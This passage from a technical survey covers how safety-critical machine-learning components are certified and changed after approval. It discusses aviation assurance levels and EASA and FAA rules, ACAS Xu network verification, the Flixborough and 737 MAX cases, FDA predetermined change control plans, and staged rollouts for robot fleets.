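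Bansal and colleagues accept that Synergistic Simplex is riskier than Perception Simplex when both functions fail. Suppose a lane error causes a crash 10 percent of the time, a missed obstacle causes one 50 percent of the time, and a lane error misleads the guard 20 percent of the time. When both functions fail, their formulas give a 55 percent chance of a crash with no guard, 10 percent with Perception Simplex and 19 percent with Synergistic Simplex. They reply that a car that has lost track of its lane is dangerous anyway, which is true, but that danger makes a guard that can still brake more valuable.

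The proof does not cover the Tempe crash, because the woman was walking into the car's path. Until about 1.5 seconds before impact, a guard that followed the lane rule would have treated her as an obstacle in the next lane and only released the accelerator. At 44 mph, the car needed 2.1 seconds of full braking to stop.

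## Certifying aircraft software and learned components

No regulator had to approve the software in Uber's test car before it drove on public roads. Aircraft makers do need approval, and must show how they developed their software as well as how it performs. This process works well for programs that people write line by line, but developers cannot produce much of the required evidence for a neural network.

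A hypothetical small cargo aircraft has a camera in its nose. A neural network finds the runway in the camera's pictures and sends the autopilot the aircraft's distance to the left or right of it. The aircraft can then land itself, while a pilot watches, at airfields that have no radio landing aids. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) includes a visual landing guidance system among the worked examples in its 2024 guidance on machine learning.

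### From a hazard to an assurance level

Approval begins with a functional hazard assessment. Before deciding how to build a function, engineers list the ways it could fail and classify each by the harm it would do, from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic". The runway finder has two main failures:

- It stops working and warns the pilot, who breaks off the landing. This gives the pilot more to do at a bad moment, so engineers might class it as major.
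- It reports a position 30 m to one side of the true one, and nobody notices. The autopilot lands the aircraft on the grass, which could be catastrophic.

Each class corresponds to a development assurance level (DAL), which sets how rigorously engineers must work. SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes two standards for this stage, ARP4754 on developing aircraft systems and ARP4761 on assessing their safety. For software, the standard DO-178C lists the objectives that the developer must meet at each level.

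| DAL | Worst failure | Objectives | Of these, needing an independent check | What tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition in every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No set amount |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | No set amount |

The largest step is between levels D and C. At level D, the developer mainly tests the finished software against its top-level requirements. From level C up, the developer must also document a detailed design and show that the code follows it.

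Engineers calculate failure rates for hardware, but for software the DAL takes the place of a rate.

If a catastrophe would require separate errors in two independent parts, ARP4754 lets designers develop one part to level A and the other to level C, or both to level B, instead of both to level A. The cargo aircraft's designers could therefore add a conventional monitor that compares the camera-based position with satellite navigation. Suppose the satellite position is too coarse to land by but accurate enough to reveal an error of more than 15 m. An error of 15 m would still leave the wheels on a runway 45 m wide. A larger error would go undetected only if the monitor also failed, so the designers could develop the monitor to level A and propose level C for the runway finder.

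### Tracing a requirement into the code

One requirement for the monitor might be to disconnect the autopilot and warn the pilot if the two positions differ by more than 15 m while the aircraft is below 100 m, or if the camera reports a fault. Developers break this down into requirements detailed enough to code from directly. They record which lines of code implement each requirement, and must remove or explain any line that implements none.

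Testers write their tests from the requirements, not from the code. They then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests exercised. For a warning that depends on three true-or-false conditions, one test that sets it off may be enough at level C, because that test runs every statement. Level B also requires a test in which the warning stays off. Level A requires testers to show that each condition can change the result by itself, which takes four of the eight combinations.

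| Positions differ by more than 15 m | Below 100 m | Camera fault | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

If the tests miss some code, the tests or the requirements may have a gap, or the code may do something nobody asked for.

### Where a neural network breaks the chain

The runway finder's code is short. It multiplies numbers from the picture by stored weights, adds up the results and repeats this layer by layer. Developers can trace this code to a requirement, review it and test it like any other, but the weights determine whether it finds runways or recognises cats. There may be several million weights, and nobody can identify the ones that implement "ignore a road that runs beside the runway".

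Structural coverage reveals almost nothing about a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every neuron helps process every input, so a single test can achieve 100 percent coverage. One picture of a runway on a sunny day would be enough, even if the network mistakes taxiways for runways. If the network relies on something accidental, like the snow behind the bears in the National Academies committee's example, there is no unexecuted line of code to reveal it.

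The network also makes some mistakes even when its developers do everything right. Conventional software may contain no error that matters, which is the hope behind using a DAL instead of a failure rate. A runway finder that is right in 99.5 percent of pictures has a known error rate of 0.5 percent, which the safety assessment has to account for.

### Learning assurance

EASA's approach to learned components is learning assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors in the training process and show that the model meets its requirements. Much of the evidence comes from the data rather than the code.

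Developers start by stating the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions the system is meant to handle. For the runway finder, these might include runway widths, approach angles, distances, light and weather. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on EASA's latest guidance, describes the domain as a "proxy" for tracing. Engineers cannot link an output to a rule, but they can show that it arose within the domain.

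The data must then cover that domain. Suppose the developers describe it with six properties and divide each into five ranges. That makes 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations, and ten pictures of each would be more than 156,000 pictures. Some combinations, such as low sun on a wet runway after snow, may occur on only a few days a year. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA also expects developers to check the labels, keep separate data for training and testing, and record how they produced each version of the model.

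EASA wants a quantified limit on how much worse the model could be on new inputs. For a finished model and n independent test pictures, one standard limit is

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the chance that the limit is wrong. If the runway finder makes 50 errors in 10,000 pictures, the measured rate is 0.5 percent. With δ at 5 percent, the formula adds 1.2 percentage points, so the true rate could be as high as 1.7 percent. A hundred times as many pictures would shrink this margin only tenfold. The limit also holds only if the test pictures resemble what the aircraft will meet, and successive frames from one landing are too alike to count separately.

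Even level C is demanding by this measure. The FAA allows about 10⁻⁵ major failures per flight hour. If the aircraft lands once an hour, the 3/n rule requires 300,000 test landings without such a failure.

Robustness tests check whether small changes to the input, such as noise, blur or a raindrop on the lens, cause large errors. After training, developers convert the model to run on the aircraft's smaller computer, often with less precise numbers, and must show that it still behaves the same. EASA calls the combined process W-shaped because it adds a second V, for data and training, to the V that engineers traditionally draw for design and testing.

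All this work is sensible, but nobody has established how much it improves reliability. Engineers have decades of flight experience to support their confidence in DO-178C, and learning assurance has no such record yet.

### The collision-avoidance networks

Engineers have verified neural networks in depth when they already had a complete specification. The best-known case is ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems meant to replace the one airliners carry now. Its developers gave a computer a model of how encounters between aircraft unfold, with penalties for collisions and needless alerts. The computer scored every piece of advice in every situation and stored the scores in a table. In ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, the possible advice is a weak or strong turn to either side, or no turn.

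The ACAS Xu table took up about two gigabytes, which is a lot for an aircraft computer. In 2016 Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues showed that a neural network could reproduce such a table in about a thousandth of the space. The table gives the right scores for each situation it lists, so engineers can compare a network with it entry by entry, but they need a proof for the situations between entries.

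In 2017, Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a tool for checking whether any input in a given range makes a neural network break a rule. They studied 45 small networks, each with five inputs and 300 units. A unit adds up its inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. For any fixed pattern of units that are on and off, the network reduces to a linear formula, which standard methods can check. There are 2³⁰⁰ such patterns, but the tool can rule out most of them in large groups. One rule was that a network must not advise "no turn" when another aircraft is near, straight ahead and approaching. They proved that 42 of the networks follow this rule. For a different rule, they found an input that made a network give the wrong advice, which testing could easily have missed.

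The runway finder is much harder to verify. Its input is a picture with perhaps a million pixels instead of five numbers. Faster tools solve only part of the problem, because nobody can define "runway" as ranges of pixel values the way engineers can define "near, straight ahead and approaching" as ranges of distance, angle and speed.

The ACAS Xu proofs covered single pieces of advice, so networks that obeyed the individual rules could still fail to prevent a collision. In 2022 Bak and Tran analysed whole encounters and found cases in which an aircraft that followed the networks' advice would collide, even with perfect sensors, instant responses and an intruder that flew in a straight line. One remedy, proposed in 2021 by a French group that included Airbus engineers, is to compare the networks with the original table in advance, region by region, and keep the table for regions where engineers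 cannot show that the networks are sound. The version of ACAS Xu that aviation standards bodies adopted uses tables throughout.

### The draft standard and its cap

SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write a standard for machine learning in aviation, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The committee began with SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a review of how well existing standards fit machine learning. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the review concluded that traditional development assurance was not enough by itself.

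According to the committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue of the standard will cover only models that are trained offline on labelled examples and do not learn in service. Developers may not use it for anything above level C, a cap the slides attribute to the novelty of the technology. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, is deferred to the second issue.

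The standard, ED-324, is late. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, still listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December. A report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

The cap leaves conventional parts responsible for preventing hazardous and catastrophic failures. On the cargo aircraft, these parts include the monitor, the flight controls and whatever disconnects the autopilot. The network can find the runway, but the safety case has to hold even when the network's position estimate is badly wrong.

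It is less clear how far designers can use architecture to lower a learned component to level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will not lower the level just because the component is a small part of a larger system. The designers of the runway finder would have to show that the monitor is independent and catches the dangerous errors. If the monitor compared the position from the camera with one from a second camera and network, they would probably struggle to show this.

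The packing robot's arm belongs in the hazardous class, which corresponds to level B. Under the cap, a company following aviation's rules could therefore use a learned model to pack the boxes, but not to keep the worker safe.

The committee's slides also state that safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". That is reasonable only if developers set separate thresholds for dangerous conditions, such as low sun on a wet runway.

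### What EASA proposes

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They respond to the European Union's AI Act and set general requirements for assurance, human factors and ethics. *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply these requirements to each part of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses, so the rules are not in force.

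In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) classifies AI into four levels by how much authority the AI has. The table adds examples to these levels.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Sorts sensor records in the background |
| 1 | Helps a person to understand or decide | Suggests a cruising altitude |
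| 2 | Acts automatically while a person oversees it | Lands the cargo aircraft while the pilot watches |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Flies the same aircraft with nobody on board |

This scale is separate from the DAL. A level 1 system could still cause a serious accident if a pilot trusts its advice, so both scales affect how much evidence EASA wants. NPA 2025-07 covers levels 1 and 2. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that it will initially limit how critical an AI system may be and will not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in operation. Developers may retrain a model offline and introduce the new version as a controlled change.

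In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a further concept paper, which extends its guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from stored knowledge and logic) and level 3. It is not law, and comments closed on 12 August. *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (2024) gave the end of 2025 as the expected date for the level 3 guidance.

According to mefby, the paper offers two ways to oversee an aircraft when nobody is watching it continuously. A remote person can step in when the system raises an alert, or an independent system can monitor the aircraft. The independent system is a guard, and it may need learned components of its own to judge as much as an attentive pilot does.

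EASA may take a long time to approve systems with this much authority. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expected no approvals above level 1 before 2035, and none until 2050 for systems that people cannot override.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA has begun with individual products instead of general rules. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety keeps existing procedures wherever they work and starts with uses where a failure would do little harm. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and only learned AI is eligible for early approval. The roadmap also suggests gaining experience on drones, cargo flights and experimental aircraft. This approach resembles bootstrapping, where a small fleet's clean record justifies a somewhat larger fleet.

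The FAA objects to the draft standard's emphasis on how developers build a model. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency would rather judge the finished model by measurable properties, including expected error, sensitivity to small input changes, behaviour outside the intended conditions, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

The objection has some merit, because a well-documented training process can still produce a bad model. But measurements alone are limited by what testing can show, which is why aviation came to rely on the development process. A regulator needs both kinds of evidence, and both are weaker for learned components than for conventional software.

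If the two regulators ask for different evidence, manufacturers will have to do much of the work twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, warn that the cost could keep machine learning out of aircraft. Their employers would bear that cost, but small firms would face the same problem.

### What has been approved so far

The clearest result in the United States is the FAA's approval of an "issue paper" setting out what evidence Collins could use to show that its small neural network meets the rules. The network recommends a cruising altitude, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The function is level D.

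This first case was well chosen because, at level D, DO-178C does not require the detailed design and code tracing that engineers cannot produce for a network. The network also replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so engineers can compare the two, much as they can compare the ACAS Xu networks with their table. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the same approach would work for a camera.

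The Swiss company Daedalean has taken longer than it hoped to win approval for PilotEye, a vision system that uses a neural network to detect objects. Warwick, in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use*, reported that the company expected to certify it by early 2025. At the Paris Airshow in 2025, Daedalean's Bas Gouverneur told Scerri of *Vertical* magazine that the company had developed a certification method with both regulators. No certificate seems to have been announced since.

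EASA was already applying its guidance to certification projects in 2023 through special conditions, which are requirements written for one product. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025, but EASA's September 2026 summary of its recent AI work listed guidance, proposed rules and research, and no approved cockpit system. Airlines use AI widely on the ground. Military Aerospace's *How AI is already changing commercial aviation* describes it planning routes, predicting maintenance needs and helping technicians inspect aircraft, and says it rarely controls the aircraft.

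### Whether the cap is too strict

Supporters of the cap can point out that every aircraft of a type would carry the same network, with the same blind spots. Years of service at levels C and D would show how well learning assurance detects them. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, goes further, telling Halldale that AI should support pilots but have no operational authority for now, and that regulators should hold it to the same standards as any other aircraft system.

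The opposing argument is that regulators should compare a learned system with what it would replace, which may be a tired pilot or nothing. *Certified Machine Learning-Based Avionics* (2024), an industry article, presents full autonomy as the next step in a long trend of automation making flying safer. EASA accepts that some AI applications improve safety in ways that conventional methods cannot.

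Some small aircraft already have conventional systems that can land them if the pilot collapses, but these depend on satellite navigation and a suitable runway. Suppose a learned system needed neither and landed safely nine times in ten. If lone pilots collapse once in ten million flight hours in places where only this system could help, it would prevent 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per flight hour.

The system could also take control when nothing was wrong. If it did so r times per hour and crashed on one landing in ten, it would cause 0.1r crashes per hour. It would do more good than harm only if r was below 9 × 10⁻⁷, or about once in 1.1 million hours. Demonstrating that for a learned trigger would take 3.3 million hours without a false takeover. A passenger could instead trigger the system with a guarded button, and a conventional override could return control to the pilot. The learned part would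 then act only when the aircraft was otherwise going to crash.

A strict hazard assessment might still class a failed landing as catastrophic and require level A, which would exclude this system. Under EASA's June concept paper, according to mefby, a system with a proven "net safety benefit" could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, unless its failure would be catastrophic. That could bring a level B function down to level C, the cap. It would not help the emergency landing system, where the case for an exception is stronger.

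Both critics and supporters of the cap can cite the accident record. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the failures of modern aircraft to flawed requirements, as with the 737 MAX, rather than to the step that verifies code against them. Critics can therefore argue that a network's lack of traceable code is a weakness only in a step that no longer causes failures. Supporters can answer that this step no longer causes failures because of tracing and testing that a network cannot undergo. They can also argue that learned components make the requirements problem worse, because part of the specification is now a collection of images, and it is harder to notice that an image is missing than that a written requirement is.

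For most functions the cap is less restrictive than it appears, because a learned component can do the difficult work while a conventional monitor checks it. The cap is more restrictive where no conventional instrument can check the output. For example, a camera might be the only equipment on board that can detect a glider with no radio transponder, and the alternative is a pilot looking out of the window. If the network that analyses the camera's images only alerts the pilot, it may fit under the cap. If it steers the aircraft automatically, a false detection could turn the aircraft into the path of another, so the function would probably need a higher assurance level than any learned component can yet reach.

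## Changing a system after it has been approved

A safety assessment describes a system as it was at the time, and a later change can make the assessment worthless. This happened at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, in 1974. The plant processed cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, in a row of connected reactors. On 27 March staff found a leaking crack in reactor 5. They removed the reactor and joined reactors 4 and 6 with a temporary pipe so that production could continue.

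Nobody made a drawing of this bypass. HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, reports that staff did only limited calculations for the pipe and none for its dog-leg shape or flexible bellows. They did not pressure-test the pipe after fitting it. On 1 June it ruptured, and the escaping vapour exploded and killed 28 workers, 18 of them in the control room. A fire on a smaller pipe nearby may have caused the rupture, but even without a fire, nobody had good grounds for thinking the bypass was sound.

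The crack probably came from an earlier improvisation. Mundy's *Flixborough 50 Years On* describes how staff had dealt with a small leak by spraying treated cooling water on the outside of the reactor. The water contained nitrates, which can crack steel under stress.

### Reviewing a change before making it

Few engineers in 1974 thought about what the industry now calls management of change. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has required it at plants with highly hazardous chemicals since 1992, under 29 CFR 1910.119. Employers must have a written procedure for addressing five matters before any change. The right-hand column applies them to a new version of the AI optimiser that sets temperatures at the resin reactor.

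| What the employer must address | Example for a retrained optimiser |
|---|---|
| Technical basis for the change | Why the old model needs replacing, and which data trained the new one |
| Effect on safety and health | Whether the new model will run closer to the shutdown temperature |
| Changes to operating procedures | What operators should do if it chooses an unfamiliar set-point |
| Time period | The date on which a trial version must come out |
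| Authorisation | Who has to approve it, besides the people who trained it |

The time period matters because people check temporary changes less carefully, as they did at Flixborough. The employer must also train the affected workers before restarting and update the plant's documents. If the change is large enough to alter the plant's recorded safety information, the employer must confirm in a further review that the equipment matches its design before hazardous chemicals go in.

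The rule exempts "replacements in kind", such as swapping a worn valve for an identical one. An owner should treat a retrained model as a change, although it could be mistaken for a replacement in kind because it may have the same name, inputs and outputs as the old one and run on the same computer. The reactor's safety calculation depended on how often the old model chose a dangerous set-point, and there is no record of how often the new one does.

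### How MCAS outgrew its safety assessment

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the aircraft handle like its predecessors. MCAS could push the nose down without pilot input. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, it put the aircraft into dives from which the pilots could not recover. The House Transportation Committee's *Nearly One Year After Launching Its Boeing 737 MAX Investigation* (2020) reports that 346 people died.

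A single failed sensor triggered MCAS in both crashes, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020). The FAA's review of the redesigned aircraft (2021) listed the use of one sensor as the first safety issue and MCAS's repeated commands as the second.

The way MCAS developed helps explain why it relied on one sensor. Boeing designed it for tightening turns at high speed, then modified it to counter the nose's tendency to rise at low speed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions, describes how MCAS evolved from "relatively benign" to "much more aggressive". The team found that Boeing had not consistently updated the functional hazard assessment or the system safety assessment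 to match. When a hazard assessment is out of date, a function that has become dangerous can keep the safeguards chosen when it was harmless.

Other checks were also out of date. Boeing assumed that pilots would immediately re-trim the aircraft to relieve heavy forces on the controls, but the crews on the accident flights did not. The FAA had delegated many approvals to Boeing's own staff and knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate. MCAS was also removed from the draft pilots' manual, so the FAA board that assesses training needs was not fully aware of the system.

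US rules allowed Boeing to certify the MAX as a modified aircraft rather than a new one. The rules require a fresh assessment of the parts that change and the parts those changes affect, and some of the MAX's requirements dated from the first 737's certification in 1967. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process, and that it worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effect or how new and old systems would interact.

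Small updates to a robot can add up. If a company raises a packing arm's top speed by 20 percent in each of four updates, each one may look minor, but the arm ends up with 2.1 times its original top speed and 4.3 times the kinetic energy at that speed. The company therefore needs to compare every version with the one it originally assessed, and to redo the hazard analysis whenever the model gains speed, force or authority.

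### Approving changes in advance

Requiring a new approval for every update also has a drawback. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* points out that the paperwork often leads European manufacturers to keep selling an unchanging model, even though its accuracy may decline as patients and clinical practice change.

The FDA can approve some changes before the manufacturer makes them. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application for the device, and may later make the changes in the plan without applying again. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the August 2025 edition of guidance first completed in December 2024, explains what a plan for an AI device should contain:

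- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it must achieve.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with the pass marks fixed beforehand.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

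Plans are optional and suit changes that improve measured performance, let the device accept new sources of input, or adapt it to a group of patients within its approved use. A manufacturer that departs from its plan, or whose retrained model misses a pass mark, probably needs a new application before making a significant change. Selling the changed device anyway would generally be illegal.

One of FDA's examples is a model that watches patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The manufacturer's plan is to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms, while keeping its sensitivity within a set margin of the original. FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose that the original detects 95 percent of real episodes and the margin is two percentage points. The retrained model detects 945 of 1,000 episodes. Treating the 95 percent as exact, the lower 95 percent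 confidence limit on the new sensitivity is

0.945 − 1.645 × √(0.945 × 0.055 / 1000) = 0.933

This is above 93 percent, so the update passes if false alarms have also fallen significantly. The manufacturer can release it, update the labelling and tell users. With only 300 test episodes, the same detection rate would give a limit of 92.3 percent, and the update would fail.

In the FDA's example of a change outside the plan, retraining doesn't change the model's sensitivity or false alarm rate, but the model can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new application to advertise this ability, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. The ability might save lives, but a doctor who acts on a wrong prediction could give an unnecessary treatment, and nobody has assessed that risk.

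The FDA's example compares each update with the original device. If the manufacturer could compare each update with the previous one instead, five updates could each lower sensitivity by two percentage points, taking it from 95 to 85 percent without breaking the rule.

A manufacturer can also get an inadequate version through a test by trying enough versions, just as a planner can get a dangerous command past a guard by proposing repeatedly. If 20 versions are all slightly too insensitive and each has an independent 5 percent chance of passing by luck, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will pass. FDA asks manufacturers how they will keep test data away from developers and how they will prevent bias if they use the same data repeatedly.

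Moving machines need more tests. FDA asks how the manufacturer will evaluate a software change's effect on the hardware and check that safety features such as alarms still work afterwards. The elbow robot's plan might allow retraining for smoother movement, as long as the clutch and mechanical stop stay the same and the new version passes tests on the real machine. Using the robot on knees would need a new application. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, supports such plans for surgical technology, particularly where the risk is moderate or high.

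### How many devices have plans

Few AI devices have such a plan, though estimates vary. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 percent. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 28 among 168 devices authorised in 2024 alone, or 16.7 percent. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 22 radiology devices cleared with plans in 2025. Together, the 28 and the 22 make 50, more than Dabek and colleagues found in all three years, so the studies must have counted differently. FDA's records may partly explain the difference, because its database and its summaries of individual devices did not match for nine of the 34 radiology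 devices with plans.

The radiology plans mostly cover retraining on new data, compatibility with more equipment, and algorithm optimisation. None of the public summaries described continuous monitoring, or how far performance would have to drift before the manufacturer retrained the model. The full plans may include more detail, but a hospital cannot check that. Dabek and colleagues found that 72 percent of the plans they studied reported all four elements they looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users.

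The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception. A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new assessment, unless the provider defined the change at the initial assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be. A proposed reform would add change control plans to the EU's medical device rules too. In either system, a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee, which excludes most responses to a surprising accident.

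### Why retraining is harder to bound than a code edit

When a programmer edits a conventional program, other engineers can trace which parts use the changed lines and concentrate their tests there. They may still miss an interaction, as the history of MCAS shows. Engineers usually cannot trace the effects of retraining a model this way, because the changed weights help process every input.

Suppose the packing robot detects people with a tiny model that measures contrast with the background (c) and height (h), each on a scale from 0 to 1. The model weights the two measurements to produce a score, and it reports a person when the score reaches 1. The company retrains the model to fix the problem with dark aprons, and training changes both weights.

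| Worker | c | h | Old score, 2c + 0.8h | New score, c + h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing, dark apron | 0.05 | 1 | 0.9 (missed) | 1.05 (detected) |
| Crouching, light apron | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 (detected) | 0.9 (missed) |

The update corrects the known fault and creates a new one for crouching workers. Real models have millions of weights or more, but the mechanism is the same. If f(x, w) is the model's output for scene x with weights w, a small change Δw alters the output by about

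∇_w f(x, w) · Δw

Training changes a network's weights by Δw to reduce errors on the training examples, but the same Δw applies to every other scene, including scenes nobody thought to test. Developers can limit the change inside the network by retraining only its last layer, but every output still passes through that layer.

A published update to a medical model brought both improvements and new errors. Fibresolve helps doctors diagnose a lung disease from CT scans, and its maker added a second model that also uses age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on the same 300 patients under a change control plan. Sensitivity rose from 41.0 to 44.6 percent. Specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom the model correctly cleared, rose from 86.6 to 88.0 percent. Both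 differences were small enough that they could be due to chance.

The two versions disagreed on ten patients. The published rates imply that the new version corrected eight errors and made two new ones. Two new errors among 300 patients are tolerable when a doctor makes the diagnosis. A robot that had started missing crouching workers would be more worrying, even if its average performance had improved. The plan's margin was also wide, allowing a loss of up to ten percentage points after accounting for uncertainty, so an update that was a few points worse could have passed.

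Some developers use a language model to judge whether an update is better. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites evidence that such judges share errors even when they come from different model families, which makes them a doubtful independent check. It proposes that any update selected by a judge also undergo an independent clinical evaluation. It reports that the FDA, in a 2026 discussion paper, asks how to evaluate a machine that supervises another but does not say what evidence a change chosen by a judge would need.

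### A staged release for a fleet of robots

A company with 10,000 packing robots can send all of them a new model overnight, and if the model has a new blind spot, every robot will have it. Suppose the blind spot causes an average of one injury per 100,000 robot-hours. If each robot works 40 hours a week, the fleet would injure about four people in the first week. A trial group of 50 robots would injure an average of 0.02 people a week, so it would probably injure nobody for months.

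Established industries provide a precedent for each stage of a more cautious release.

| Stage | What the company does | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen version | Fixes the weights and gives the version a number | Aircraft configuration control, and draft aviation rules against learning in service |
| Replay | Runs the model on recordings of past accidents and near misses | Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash with later software |
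| Silent running | Feeds the model live sensor data and records its commands, while the old version moves the robot | Process plants that run a new optimiser as an adviser before letting it control anything |
| Small group | Lets the new version control a few robots | Small first-year fleets of new aircraft |
| Rollback | Returns to the old version if problems pass a limit set beforehand | CISA's advice to set thresholds for reverting to conventional control |

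Neither replay nor silent running can show what would have happened if the machine had followed the new model's commands. If the old model moved the arm right and the new one would have moved it left, the recording shows only how the worker reacted to the movement to the right. Engineers can compare the two commands, but they need a simulator or a real trial to find out what would have happened after a movement to the left.

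Silent running also shows how much of the earlier evidence still applies. If the old version has the 20 million clean hours from the earlier example, those hours put its failure rate at no more than about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The new version may share that rate and add failures of its own. After 100,000 silent hours without a dangerous difference between the two, the added rate could still be 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or 200 times the old bound. A month of silent running on the whole fleet would lower that to about 12 times the old bound.

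Injuries are too rare to base the rollback limit on, so the company needs to count something more frequent, such as emergency stops. Suppose the old version has two stops per 1,000 hours. The 50 trial robots work 2,000 hours a week, so they should have about four stops. If the company rolls back at ten stops in a week, chance alone will trigger a rollback in fewer than one week in 100. But an update that doubles the rate will reach the limit in only 28 percent of weeks. Counting for four weeks and rolling back at 27 stops keeps false alarms about as rare and detects a doubled rate 83 percent of the time.

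An injury, or an emergency stop that should have happened and didn't, should end the trial immediately, whatever the count. The old version must also still work with the machine's current hardware. If the company has fitted new grippers in the meantime, the old software could send them the wrong commands.

The FDA asks device makers whether they have criteria for rolling back an update, whether they will release it everywhere at once, and how they will track harm from each version. No robotics or self-driving company seems to publish its rollback criteria. Waymo approves each release through a safety case, but outsiders cannot tell how badly a release would have to perform before Waymo withdrew it.

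### How accidents lead to better designs

Aviation has several ways to report faults back to designers. Investigators publish their findings after accidents. NASA runs a confidential scheme in which pilots, mechanics and others can report mistakes and near misses, including their own, with some protection from penalties. Regulators can issue airworthiness directives, which legally require owners to inspect or repair every aircraft of a type, or to change how they operate it.

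The remedy in a directive can still be too weak. Nine days after the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that added instructions to the flight manual for dealing with a stabiliser that moves by itself. It left MCAS unchanged and relied on pilots to recognise the problem and follow the procedure. The second crash came four months later, and the FAA grounded the aircraft in the United States within three days. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA review how it chooses interim measures after a fatal accident.

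Process plants have to investigate near misses as well as accidents. Under the OSHA rule, an employer must begin investigating within 48 hours of any incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release. The team must include someone who knows the process, and a contractor's employee if the contractor's work was involved. The employer must resolve the findings, review the report with the workers whose jobs it concerns, and keep it for five years.

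Medical device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions to the FDA, which publishes the reports in a searchable database, and these reports can lead to recalls. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) notes that diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause of AI device recalls, followed by delay or loss of function. Such a database is much more useful if each report includes the software version, because investigators can then tell whether an update introduced a fault.

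Industrial robots have no equally complete system. American employers must report workplace deaths to OSHA within eight hours and certain serious injuries within 24 hours, but the chemical-plant rule does not cover near misses at a packing bench. OSHA regulates employers, not robot makers, so it cannot order every robot of one type out of service as the FAA grounded the MAX.

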